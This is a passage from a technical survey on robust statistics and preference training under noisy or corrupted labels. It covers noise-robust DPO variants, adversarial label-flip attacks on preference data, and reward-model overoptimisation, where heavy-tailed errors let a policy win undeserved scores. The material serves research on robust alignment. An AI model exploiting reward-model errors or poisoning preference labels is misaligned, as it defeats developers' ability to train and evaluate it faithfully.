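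They prove that the solution approaches the true x as n grows, again in the sense that a large difference between the two becomes ever less likely. The measurement errors can follow any distribution with finite variance, even an unknown one, but the measurements must be independent and their errors must have mean zero.

Rare runs in which the estimate of δ is too low can again make the average squared error explode. Harrach and colleagues therefore add an emergency stop, which keeps α from falling below 1/n. They tested it on a severely ill-posed heat problem with occasional very large measurement errors, using 200 simulated runs for each n. The table gives the root mean square error relative to the size of x, so an answer of zero would have an error of 1.

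| Measurements per run | Discrepancy principle | With emergency stop | α fixed at 1/√n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 572 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 79 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 107 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

The huge errors in the first results column come from 37 of 200 runs at the smallest n and 18 of 200 at the largest. In these runs, the true error of the mean was on average only 1.9 times the estimate, so underestimating the noise by about half was enough to ruin the solution. Even with the emergency stop and 100,000 measurements, the typical error was 31%, which shows how little a severely ill-posed problem gains from more data.

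Inflating the estimate can also protect against underestimates. Harrach and colleagues show that multiplying it by slightly more than √(2 log log n), which is about 2.2 for 100,000 measurements, guarantees convergence for almost every sequence of measurements.

*Increasing the relative smoothness of stochastically sampled data* (Jahn, 2021) uses repeated measurements to estimate the variance of each component separately, instead of only the overall noise level δ. It then rescales the components before applying the discrepancy principle. Rescaling can help because a worst-case analysis assumes that all the noise could fall where A amplifies it most, which usually doesn't happen. Jahn proves that the method can converge faster than the worst-case rate.

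None of this works if the repeats share an error. Suppose the errors of 0.01 in the three-component example are systematic and appear in every measurement. As the number of repeats grows, the estimated δ falls towards zero and the discrepancy principle selects ever smaller values of α. The error in the solution then rises towards 1.01, even though the average of the measurements becomes almost perfectly reproducible. More repeats can therefore make the answer worse, because they lead to a closer fit to data that are wrong.

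### From measurements to ratings

These works deal with measurements and mathematical operators, so applying them to human feedback is an inference by analogy, not an established result. Here, x stands for the true reward scores, the data are the recorded shares of labels, and A is the process that turns scores into shares.

This process also suppresses some information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an error of one percentage point in the share changes the inferred margin by about 0.04 when the true margin is 0, and by about 0.57 when it is 4. Similarly, if the responses in the training pairs hardly differ in some respect, such as length, small errors in the labels can cause a large error in the reward model's estimate of how much length matters. This error may go unnoticed until the trained model starts to write much longer responses.

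The idea behind the discrepancy principle carries over well. Suppose that 20% of the labels are flipped at random and that all the true preferences are clear. The true scores then agree with 80% of the labels, so a reward model that agrees with 95% of its training labels has memorised many of the flips. A developer who believed that only 5% were flipped would see nothing wrong with the same figure. (Stopping the training earlier is itself a form of regularisation, and a later section covers when to stop.)

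An unknown flip rate ε, however, is closer to an unknown A than to an unknown δ. Regularisation theory normally assumes that A is known and that errors are added to the data afterwards, but uniform flips change A itself, because they multiply every share's distance from one half by 1 − 2ε. The random variation that remains corresponds to δ, and a developer knows its size fairly well. If 100 people independently label the same pair, the typical error of the share is at most five percentage points. The discrepancy principle can't determine ε, because frequent flips and weak preferences can fit the same shares equally well.

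The veto doesn't strictly apply to reward models, because they have a finite number of parameters and developers can usually accept a method that works for likely errors, even if it wouldn't work for every conceivable one. It therefore doesn't prove that tuning on held-out labels must fail. Such tuning can work well if the errors are random and independent.

The argument in its proof is still relevant to systematic errors. If raters favour long answers regardless of quality, their labels could be exact data for a reward that values length or noisy data for one that doesn't. This is the same ambiguity as with the value of one millionth, and it doesn't depend on how many parameters the reward model has. More labels of the same kind can't resolve it, so the developer needs outside information, such as a trusted sample or a limit on the share of labels that could be wrong.

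## Learning when an unknown share of labels is wrong

A limit on the share of wrong labels can help even a developer who knows nothing else about the errors. Robust statistics, the study of methods that tolerate partly corrupted data, usually starts from a model that Huber published in 1964:

data = (1 − c) × genuine distribution + c × arbitrary distribution.

Each data point comes from the process of interest with probability 1 − c and from an arbitrary distribution with probability c, the corrupted share. The corrupted points may scatter randomly or all err in the same direction, so the model also covers systematic error. Random flips are a mild special case in which the arbitrary distribution is the genuine one with A and B swapped.

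### The limit at one half

Suppose half of the ratings of a response cluster around 2 and the other half around 8. If half of the ratings could be corrupted, either cluster could be the genuine one, and more ratings would only locate both clusters more precisely without showing which is genuine.

When less than half of the points are corrupted, the genuine points are in the majority, which limits how far the corrupted ones can move the median. A few enormous values, by contrast, can move the mean by any amount. If the genuine values follow a normal distribution and all the corrupted ones lie far to one side, the median of a very large sample moves by 0.14 standard deviations when 10% of the points are corrupted, 0.32 at 20%, 0.97 at 40% and 2.06 at 49%.

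Extra structure in the data can lift the limit. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) considers regression, where the task is to predict an outcome from several features. If the corruption affects only the outcomes and is unrelated to the features, it can still be possible to recover the right relationship when the corrupted share is close to 1, because the genuine points all support that relationship and the corrupted ones don't consistently support any other. Raters who err more often on long responses would violate the condition that corruption is unrelated to the features.

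### Lepski's method

Even when the corrupted share is below one half, most robust algorithms need an upper bound on it. *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) describes the resulting dilemma. An algorithm that assumes a corrupted share of at most 10% guarantees an error of at most f(0.1), where f is a known function that grows with the assumed share. If the real share is 15%, the guarantee no longer holds and the error can be arbitrarily large. Assuming a larger share reduces this risk but weakens the guarantee.

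For example, a trimmed mean might discard the highest and lowest tenth of the values and average the rest. If 15% of the values are far too high, a third of those stay in the average. A cautious developer could assume that 40% of the values are corrupted, but would then have to accept a wide margin of error even on clean data.

Jain and colleagues remove the need for a bound with a form of Lepski's method, a general technique from the early 1990s.

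1. Run the algorithm for several assumed shares.
2. Around each estimate, mark the interval that must contain the true value if the assumed share is large enough.
3. Keep the smallest share whose interval overlaps the intervals of all larger shares.

Suppose this produces the following results.

| Assumed corrupted share | Estimate | Interval | Range common to this and all larger shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
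| 0.4 | 1.3 ± 0.8 | 0.5 to 2.1 | 0.5 to 2.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 ± 0.4 | 0.7 to 1.5 | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 ± 0.2 | 1.0 to 1.4 | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| 0.05 | 1.9 ± 0.1 | 1.8 to 2.0 | None |

The last interval overlaps the first but not the second or third, so the method stops at 0.1 and returns 1.2. This lack of overlap also shows that more than 5% of the data are corrupted, since otherwise all four intervals would contain the true value and therefore overlap.

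The method works because every interval for a large enough share contains the true value, so these intervals must overlap. The chosen share is therefore never larger than the smallest sufficient one on the list, and its interval overlaps the interval for that sufficient share. It follows that the error is at most three times what the algorithm would guarantee if the developer had known which share to use. (The Bakushinskii veto doesn't prevent this, because here a small corrupted share can cause only a small error.)

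Choosing any point common to the overlapping intervals lowers the factor from three to two, although such a point can be hard to compute when the estimate has many dimensions. Jain and colleagues prove that no method can do better than two. Suppose the interval is 0 ± 1 for a large share and 1.01 ± 0.01 for a small one. If the small share is sufficient, the true value must be 1, the only common point, so a method has to return a value very close to 1. If only the large share is sufficient, the true value could be −1, and the error would be about 2, twice the guaranteed error of 1.

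Testing only a finite list of shares also weakens the guarantee, typically by at most another 10% if each share is 1.1 times the next. Covering shares from 50% down to 1% then takes about 40 runs, which is very little computation for a median but a lot for a language model.

The method can fail when the natural spread of the values is unknown as well as the corrupted share. Suppose 90% of the values are 0 and 10% are 21. Every genuine value may be 0, with a tenth of the data corrupted, or nothing may be corrupted and the true mean may be 2.1. A limit on either the corrupted share or the natural spread would help to distinguish these cases, but Jain and colleagues prove that without either limit, no algorithm can guarantee the usual accuracy. Preference labels have a similar problem, because frequent flips and weak preferences can produce the same share of labels for each response.

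### A good estimate with an unknown margin of error

In the example, the developer can't justify reporting 1.2 ± 0.2, because the overlap at 0.1 doesn't prove that the corrupted share is at most 10%. If it is 20%, the true value could be 0.8, which lies in the first two intervals but outside the third. The estimate of 1.2 would still be decent, since its error is small compared with what a corrupted share of 20% can cause, but the developer couldn't tell how large the error might be.

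Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, worked out what this ignorance costs for the mean of normally distributed data. They required an interval that contains the true mean with the promised probability for every corrupted share up to 5%. If the statistician knows the share c, the best possible width for n data points is of the order

1/√n + c.

If the statistician doesn't know c, it is of the order

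1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/c)).

A statistician who knows that the data are clean can halve the width by collecting four times as many points. But one who has to allow for corruption must raise the number of points to its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion, even if none of the points are corrupted.

The reason is that a few corrupted points can hide a small shift in the mean. Data that look normally distributed around 0 could come mostly from a normal distribution with a slightly higher mean, with the corrupted points filling in where that distribution has too few. The shift can be detected only among extremely high values, where the shifted distribution has too many. Such values are rare, and the most extreme value in a sample of n points grows only like √(log n).

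Luo and Gao also give an explicit formula for an interval that doesn't use c. It combines the data's quantiles at many levels, each of which limits the mean from one side. With a million clean points and 95% confidence, the formula gives an interval of about ±0.45 standard deviations. Taking the median and allowing for the worst that 5% corruption could do gives about ±0.07, and someone who knew the data were clean could use ±0.002. The formula's interval keeps shrinking as the data grow, unlike the median-based one, but it would need an impossible amount of data to become the narrower of the two. A better-tuned formula might give a much narrower interval, because the theory determines only how fast the width shrinks. For now, a firm upper limit of 5% on the corruption seems more useful in practice than the formula.

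*Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) notes that much of nonparametric statistics allows no such adaptive intervals. Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, restrict the corruption to arbitrary shifts in the means of some data points, with the same normal measurement noise at every point. Under this restriction, not knowing the corrupted share widens the interval but doesn't worsen the rate at which the estimate improves. If the size of the measurement noise is also unknown, the interval's width shrinks no faster than n^(−1/8) for n data points, so halving it takes at least 256 times as much data.

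### Confidence in yes-or-no feedback

For thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a confidence interval for the true rate may stay wide however many ratings there are. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) gives the example of data with 90% zeros and 10% ones. The true rate of ones could be 10% with no corruption, or 0% with a tenth of the data corrupted. A valid interval has to include both values, so it's at least ten percentage points wide.

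The same reasoning gives the possible range for a chatbot with 70% positive ratings, even with unlimited data.

| Largest corrupted share considered possible | Possible true rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 70% |
| 5% | 68.4% to 73.7% |
| 10% | 66.7% to 77.8% |
| 20% | 62.5% to 87.5% |

The width of the uncertainty range depends on the largest share of corrupted data the developer can't rule out, not on the true share. Ruling out a corrupted share of 20% can narrow the range more than collecting another million ratings.

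The range is much narrower when the ratings are almost unanimous. If none of 1,000 users reports a problem, and the developer knows only that the corrupted share is below one half, a formula from Cho and colleagues puts the true rate of problems at no more than about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. The formula assumes that corruption affects ratings regardless of their content. If a software fault deletes exactly the records that report a problem, 1,000 records without complaints are no evidence that problems are rare.

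Grouping ratings by rater also helps. Suppose each of n raters gives m ratings, and a corrupted rater can give any number of positive ones. For true rates that aren't close to 0 or 1, the best width is then of the order

(1/√m) × (1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/c))) + 1/m.

The width now falls as each rater gives more ratings, because a rater with an unusual total becomes easier to recognise. However, the model assumes that all genuine raters approve with the same probability. If their tastes differ, a genuine rater may also have an unusual total.

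### Corruption rates that differ between data points

Developers often have labels from several sources and know that some are more reliable than others. In *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025) give each data point its own probability of being corrupted. They assume the statistician knows these probabilities, at least up to a constant factor, for instance from each source's past performance.

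For the mean of values within a fixed range, they prove that the best possible squared error is proportional to the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of

1/N(t) + t²,

where N(t) is the number of points with a corruption probability of at most t. The first part is ordinary random variation, which more data reduce. The second is the damage that corrupted points can do if they all pull in the same direction, and more data of the same quality don't reduce it.

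Suppose a developer has 400 expert labels, 1% of them corrupted, and 10,000 crowd labels, 10% of them corrupted. Ignoring constant factors, the typical error is 0.05 with the expert labels alone and 0.10 with all the labels, so the developer should leave the crowd labels out. If only 3% of the crowd labels were corrupted, using all the labels would lower the error to 0.03.

A sharp threshold achieves the best possible rate here, but Chaudhuri and colleagues also derive weights that fall gradually to zero as the corruption rate rises. In preliminary simulations, these weights sometimes did better than the threshold. Both approaches need rough corruption rates for all the data, so neither solves the problem of an unknown share. They do show that a few clean labels can be more useful than many doubtful ones, even when most of the doubtful ones are right.

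### Conservative DPO and robust DPO

Preference training has its own methods for wrong labels, and the two simplest require a flip rate ε. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. Ordinary DPO minimises −log p. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, minimises

−(1 − ε) log p − ε log(1 − p),

and robust DPO (rDPO), the method of Chowdhury and colleagues, minimises

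[−(1 − ε) log p + ε log(1 − p)] / (1 − 2ε).

cDPO treats each label as mostly right and slightly wrong, which is ordinary label smoothing. rDPO subtracts the loss for the reversed label where cDPO adds it. Its divisor follows from requiring that flips cancel out on average.

1. Let L be the DPO loss for the correct label and L′ the loss for the reversed one. Look for a corrected loss of the form a × (loss for the recorded label) + b × (loss for its reversal).
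2. With probability 1 − ε the record is correct and the corrected loss is aL + bL′. With probability ε the record is reversed and the loss is aL′ + bL.
3. The average is [(1 − ε)a + εb]L + [(1 − ε)b + εa]L′. It should equal L, so the first bracket must be 1 and the second 0.
4. The second condition gives b = −εa / (1 − ε). Inserting this into the first gives a = (1 − ε) / (1 − 2ε) and b = −ε / (1 − 2ε).

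The divisor 1 − 2ε, where ε is the flip rate, is Youden's J for a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 1 − ε, so rDPO applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to a training loss. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error of the fitted model grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε). At a flip rate of 40%, the error is five times as large as with clean labels.

rDPO doesn't look for wrong labels. In DPO, each label pushes the model with a weight of 1 − p. cDPO lowers every weight by ε, while rDPO raises every weight by ε / (1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.1, a label with p = 0.05 has a weight of 0.95 in DPO, 0.85 in cDPO and about 1.08 in rDPO. If that label is wrong, rDPO pushes harder in the wrong direction than DPO does, and relies on the more numerous correct labels to make up for it.

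Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT2-large to write positive film reviews, using preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. They left out pairs with nearly equal scores. A sentiment classifier gave the resulting reviews an average reward of 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO trained on clean labels also reached 0.99.

### What a wrong flip rate does

If 90% of people prefer A in many similar pairs and 10% of the labels are flipped, 82% of the labels favour A. The table shows how the probability that a model with unlimited data would learn for A depends on the flip rate the developer assumes.

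| Assumed ε | cDPO | rDPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 0.10 (correct) | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | No finite margin |

Even with the correct flip rate, cDPO doesn't recover the true preference. Flipped labels already pull the estimated preference toward 50%, and cDPO pulls it further. But a wrong ε never makes cDPO reverse the order of the two responses, as long as ε is below one half. rDPO recovers the true preference exactly at the correct rate, but it exaggerates preferences when ε is too high. For example, if the assumed rate is 20%, no true preference could produce more than 80% of labels for A. If more than 80% of the labels do favor A, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit.

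rDPO can run into this problem even with the correct ε. When each pair has a single label, a model large enough to memorise the labels sees 100% agreement on every pair, and the loss again has no minimum. cDPO has a minimum at p = 1 − ε for every memorised label, which caps the margin at 2.2 for ε = 0.1. So cDPO mainly limits memorisation, while rDPO corrects an average and needs something else, such as a short training run, to prevent memorisation.

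Assuming too much label noise can make preference estimates less accurate. In simulations by Luo and colleagues with no flipped labels, the relative error of the estimated preferences was 0.162 for DPO and 0.445 for rDPO, which assumed a positive flip rate.

Lepski's method does not suit the choice of ε for rDPO. It relies on algorithms that remain valid when the assumed share is too high, so that the intervals for large shares always contain the truth, whereas rDPO gives wrong answers when ε is too high as well as when it is too low. Lepski's method also needs a known error bound for each assumed share, and nobody has a usable one for a large language model. Jain and colleagues leave open whether the method extends to regression and to gradient descent, the basis of neural-network training.

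### Dr. DPO, ROPO and R3M

Three methods from 2024 avoid a known flip rate, but each relies on another assumption and a setting that the developer has to choose.

| Method | What the developer sets | What the method assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dr. DPO | How far the clean data may differ from the recorded data | The clean data are not too different |
| ROPO | The share of labels to drop | Wrong labels have a high loss |
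| R3M | The penalty for adjusting a margin | Wrong labels are rare |

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduces Dr. DPO, which uses distributionally robust optimisation. This approach considers a set of data distributions near the recorded one, and the size of the set replaces the flip rate. According to Luo and colleagues, Dr. DPO guards against worst-case noise in this way but, like cDPO and rDPO, treats all comparisons alike. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* also reports that DPO already tolerates one other kind of noise. DPO at first earned lower rewards when the starting model had been fine-tuned on lower-quality text, but the difference disappeared once training had moved the model far enough from its starting point.

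ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, alternates between training the model and dropping the labels with the highest loss. It blends the DPO loss with a simpler one, 1 − p, and in the main experiments the simpler loss has 14 times the weight. If a share ε of the labels is flipped, the average of the simpler loss becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)(1 − p).

The flips shift and compress the loss, but its minimum stays in the same place as long as ε is below one half. The developer therefore doesn't need to know ε. The price is that the simpler loss keeps only the direction of each preference. If 60% of people prefer A, the best-fitting model gives A a probability of 100%. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss partly to avoid erasing minority preferences in this way. (They also note that cDPO tolerates flips fully only at ε = 0.5. But there its target is one half for every pair, so it learns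 nothing from the labels at all.)

The blended loss gives less weight to labels that have a low probability p under the model. A label with p = 0.05 has a weight of about 0.4, compared with 0.95 in DPO. In one experiment, researchers had flipped 60% of the labels that ROPO would drop, compared with about 34% of those dropped when ranking by the ordinary DPO loss. For each dropped pair, ROPO also generates new responses from the model and adds a comparison in which an original response is labeled better than a new one. This assumes that the new responses are worse than both originals.

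ROPO drops 20% of the labels by default. Liang and colleagues recommend this figure because they expect 20 to 30% noise in typical preference data, but they acknowledge that dropping a fixed share can remove too many labels or too few. They trained Mistral-7B with each of four methods on UltraFeedback with 40% of the labels flipped, and GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate was 87.7% for ROPO, 83.2% for rDPO, 82.7% for DPO and 58.9% for cDPO.

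Liang and colleagues' results for the separate parts of their method don't support their claim that the filter is the most effective part. With 40% of labels flipped, the blended loss alone raised DPO's win rate by 3.7 points, the filter added another 1.7, and the new comparisons then lowered it by 0.4. With no added flips, the blended loss lowered the win rate by 1.4 points, and only the new comparisons brought it above DPO's. On a summarisation dataset without added flips, the full method beat DPO by 16 points. They attribute this gain to errors already in the data, but the new comparisons may also have contributed, so it isn't clear evidence of robustness to noise.

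Bukharin and colleagues proposed R3M, which gives each comparison its own adjustment to the margin. A penalty proportional to the size of the adjustments keeps most of them at zero. If the penalty per unit is 0.5, an adjustment reduces the total loss only when the label's usual weight, 1 − p, is above 0.5. The adjustment then accounts for part of the disagreement between the label and the model and lowers the weight to 0.5, which limits the influence of any one label.

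Under R3M, a flipped label still pulls the estimate in the wrong direction, up to a limit. Luo and colleagues point out that R3M's theory therefore requires the number of wrong labels to grow more slowly than the dataset, so that their share falls towards zero. In practice, collecting more labels from the same raters doesn't reduce the share that are wrong. In Luo and colleagues' simulations with random flips, a regression with the same kind of penalty had a relative error of 0.393, compared with 0.632 for DPO and a slightly higher 0.406 for rDPO. When the flips occurred only in clear comparisons, the regression flagged 99% of the flipped labels, but also 35% of the correct ones.

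### How newer comparisons rank these methods

In comparisons from 2026, newer methods beat every older method tested, but the ranking of the older methods varied. *CompassDPO* (2026) tested methods on safety preferences with 0 to 30% of the labels flipped. Dr. DPO was the strongest older method. The performance of cDPO and rDPO declined more slowly than that of DPO as flips increased, but still dropped noticeably at the higher rates. The paper's own method, which limits updates that conflict with the model's current margins, did best at every flip rate.

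Luo and colleagues flipped some of the labels in UltraFeedback and found that cDPO did worse than DPO with no correction. The average win rate was 45.3% for rDPO, 40.7% for DPO and 36.8% for cDPO, although rDPO and cDPO both used the rate at which the researchers had flipped labels. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO reached about 54% without that information. After a single pass through the data, DPO, rDPO and cDPO were within about a point of one another, so their ranking may depend on how long training lasts.

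The rate supplied to rDPO was probably too low, because UltraFeedback has errors of its own. If 10% of the original labels were wrong, randomly flipping 20% of all labels would make 26% wrong. The low rate could explain part of rDPO's deficit. A developer who estimated only one source of error would also set the rate too low.

Recent studies provide less evidence for ROPO and R3M. According to Luo and colleagues, PLC-DPO's developers reported that it beat cDPO, Dr. DPO and ROPO, among others, at every flip rate they added. Luo and colleagues didn't run Dr. DPO or ROPO, and they tested R3M's approach only in the simplified simulations. In each of these comparisons, a new method's developers also chose the datasets and settings, so the consistent wins for newer methods are weaker evidence than they seem.

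These tests also flip labels at random, whereas Huber's model allows errors to fall wherever they do the most harm. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who chooses which labels to reverse. The paper's simplest defence computes how much reversing each label could change training, then removes the K pairs with the largest effect. The result is the same whichever response the label favours, so an attacker can't hide a pair by flipping its label. But the defence also discards correct labels on influential pairs, and the developer has to choose K without knowing how many labels the attacker has reversed.

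## How hard a noisy signal can be optimised

A response usually gets the highest score in a group partly because it is good and partly because its score is too high, so picking the top score selects for error as well as quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The damage depends on how much of the variation in scores is error and on the shape of the error's distribution, which is harder to estimate.

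### How much of a gain is real

Suppose a response's score is its true quality X plus an error Z, and that X and Z are independent and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues prove that the expected true gain is then

proxy gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)),

counting both gains from the average response.

If true quality and error have equal variances, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, measured in standard deviations of true quality. The highest of 64 scores lies on average 2.34 of the scores' standard deviations above the mean, or 2.34 × √2 = 3.31 in these units. On average, half of that is a gain in true quality, 1.66, and the other half is error. A perfect judge would gain 2.34 from the same 64 responses, and would need only about 13 to gain 1.66.

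Noise therefore reduces the true gain by less than the factor of one half suggests. The true gain is half the gain in score, but 71% of what a perfect judge could achieve, because that share is the square root of the factor. Even with a factor of 0.1, picking the highest-scoring of 64 would raise quality by 0.74, although it would raise the score by 7.4.

Averaging several ratings of each response raises the factor. With three independent ratings per response, it is 0.75, and the true gain from 64 responses is 2.03. Using the same 192 ratings on 192 responses, one each, would give a true gain of 1.93. Repeated ratings can therefore be more useful when the aim is to pick a single response, whereas rating new items is often better for training.

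### Estimating the factor from two ratings

Under these assumptions, the factor equals the correlation between two independent ratings of the same response. Both ratings contain the same X, so their covariance is Var(X), and each has a variance of Var(X) + Var(Z). A developer can therefore estimate the factor by having two raters score the same few hundred responses and correlating their scores, without knowing the responses' true quality.

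Asking the same rater twice gives only an upper limit on the share of an apparent gain that is real, because stable errors repeat and look like quality. In the earlier five-point example, responses account for 53% of the variance in single ratings and differences between raters for another 20%. If those differences reflect personal tastes for different responses, two ratings by one person correlate at 0.73, but only 53% of the apparent gain is real when that person picks the best response. This assumes the stable errors are unrelated to true quality. The correlation between different raters is also too high if they share an error.

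A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so its retest correlation is 1 even if the scores are wrong. A better check is to have experts rate a random sample of responses, then fit a straight line that predicts their ratings from the model's scores. The slope shows how much true quality rises per point of score, and random errors in the experts' ratings don't bias it. But a random sample contains few responses with the very high scores that optimisation selects.

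### When more optimisation does harm

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, and optimised against the proxies. The true reward, as scored by the large model, first rose and then fell. If the proxies' errors had always been normal and independent of quality, the true reward would have kept rising as long as the proxy score did. The labels contained no random errors, since each favoured the response that the large model scored higher. The proxies' errors came from learning from a limited number of correct labels.

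For best-of-N selection, the true reward followed the curve

d(α − βd),

which peaks at d = α / (2β). Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected responses depart from the starting model's usual output. It equals log N − (N − 1)/N, or 3.2 for N = 64. The constants α and β have to be fitted to measurements of true reward, so the formula can't locate the peak for a developer who has none.

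One possible cause of such a fall is heavy-tailed error, where extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. The next table compares two kinds of error, each with a variance of 1, the same as that of true quality. The first is normally distributed. In the second, 99% of scores are exactly right, and the other 1% are 10 points too high or too low, with equal chance.

| Responses to choose from | True gain, normal errors | True gain, rare large errors | Score gain, rare large errors |
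| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.01 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.63 | 2.40 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 1.72 | 4.47 |
| 256 | 2.00 | 1.04 | 8.27 |

Two independent ratings would have a correlation of 0.5 whether errors are normal or rare and large, so the variance doesn't show which kind they are. Picking the top-scoring response from 256 instead of 64 raises the true gain if errors are normal, but lowers it by 40% if they are rare and large, even though the selected response's score almost doubles. With many more responses, the true gain in this example would recover, because several would have the same 10-point error in their favour and the choice between them would depend on quality.

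True quality doesn't recover under stricter selection if the errors follow a power law, which has no largest value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves this for true quality that lies within a fixed range. As selection gets stricter, quality first rises, then falls back to the average of unselected responses. When a power-law error exceeds a given value, it typically does so by an amount proportional to that value. The worst responses need the largest errors to pass a high threshold, so those that pass tend to overshoot it the furthest. If true quality has a heavier tail than the error, however, the highest scores mostly reflect true quality.

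El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. Selecting a share of candidates smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between score and true quality. At ρ = 0.9 that share is about half, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is better read as a warning than as a threshold, because much stricter selection still helps when errors are normal, and in one of their heavy-tailed examples selection became harmful only at around one candidate in four million.

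### Why a distance penalty may not help

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model grows with the KL divergence from it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors give the scores a heavy tail, a model can reach any average score while keeping this divergence as small as one likes. The model would answer as usual nearly all the time and very rarely produce a response with an enormous, undeserved score.

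Suppose the starting model's responses score above t with probability 1/t³. Raising that probability to 1/t adds at least about one point to the average score, since each such response is worth more than t points. The divergence is roughly

(1/t) × log(t²),

which is 0.014 for t = 1,000 and 0.00003 for t = 1,000,000. The more extreme the scores, the less the same improvement costs. If scores followed a normal distribution, high ones would be so rare that the cost would instead grow with t, to roughly t/2.

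The theorem shows that such a model exists, not that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues note that no such model can exist if the score is bounded, although bounding it creates other errors when true quality has rare extreme values, as financial returns do. They also prove that if the errors have light tails and are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

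Whether errors are independent of quality matters as much as how heavy their tails are. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normal and the errors are normal with a mean of zero, but only responses within one standard deviation of average quality have any error. Under extreme selection, the true quality of the chosen responses should settle at one standard deviation above average, because the best responses in the noisy group need the smallest errors to reach a high score. Kwa and colleagues state instead that the gain falls back to zero. If only responses between one and two standard deviations below average had such errors, extreme selection would end with responses one standard deviation below average. Raters who judge good answers reliably but are erratic about confident nonsense could produce this pattern. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the loss can be unlimited if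 errors have the same variance at every level of quality but the heaviest tails for the worst options.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were approximately normal. A search for text with extreme scores also found nothing dangerous, since using its best result in 1% of responses would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13. True reward still fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors there depended on response quality. This is decent evidence about two small models, but the tails of a score are only indirect evidence about the tails of its error.

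### Stopping early

A developer who can't rule out harmful errors can stop optimising before they matter. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule for when to stop. They describe a reward as a vector with one number for each action in each situation, and a policy as a vector of how often it takes each of those actions. After removing the parts of each reward that no policy can affect, they use the angle θ between the proxy reward and the true reward to measure how different the two are. At 0° the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

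Training starts in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, and has to turn when it reaches the limits of what a policy can do. Suppose the current direction is at an angle φ to the proxy. The true reward may lie up to θ further away, so the next step is certain to do no harm only if φ + θ is at most 90°. This is equivalent to

proxy gain per unit of change in the policy ≥ sin θ × length of the proxy vector.

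Training should stop when the gain falls below this limit. If θ is 30°, that happens once progress has slowed to half its maximum rate. If θ is 60°, it happens at 87% of that rate, and if θ is 90°, training shouldn't start.

The rule requires an upper bound on θ, and an estimate of the noise could help to set one. In the best-of-64 example, the score's correlation with true quality is 0.71, which is the cosine of 45°. That angle is only analogous to θ, which compares rewards for actions in an environment, not ratings of responses. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ directly if experts can evaluate the true reward. If the bound is too small, the rule may permit as much harm as training without it. A bound that is too large is safe but stops training sooner than necessary, much as overestimating the noise level does in the discrepancy principle.

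They tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Without it, true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The rule prevented every fall, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. It lost this much because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle could fall, even though most would still rise. The rule also requires knowing how often a policy takes every action in every situation. Estimating this for a large system would take a lot of resources, and the estimates would be noisy.

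### How much optimisation the labels support

The amount of preference data also limits how far optimisation can go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a best possible gain that is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, the labels contain too little information to guide further optimisation. The permitted divergence should therefore grow with log M, which means that doubling the data justifies an increase of about 0.7. The gain itself grows very slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises √log M by only 22%.

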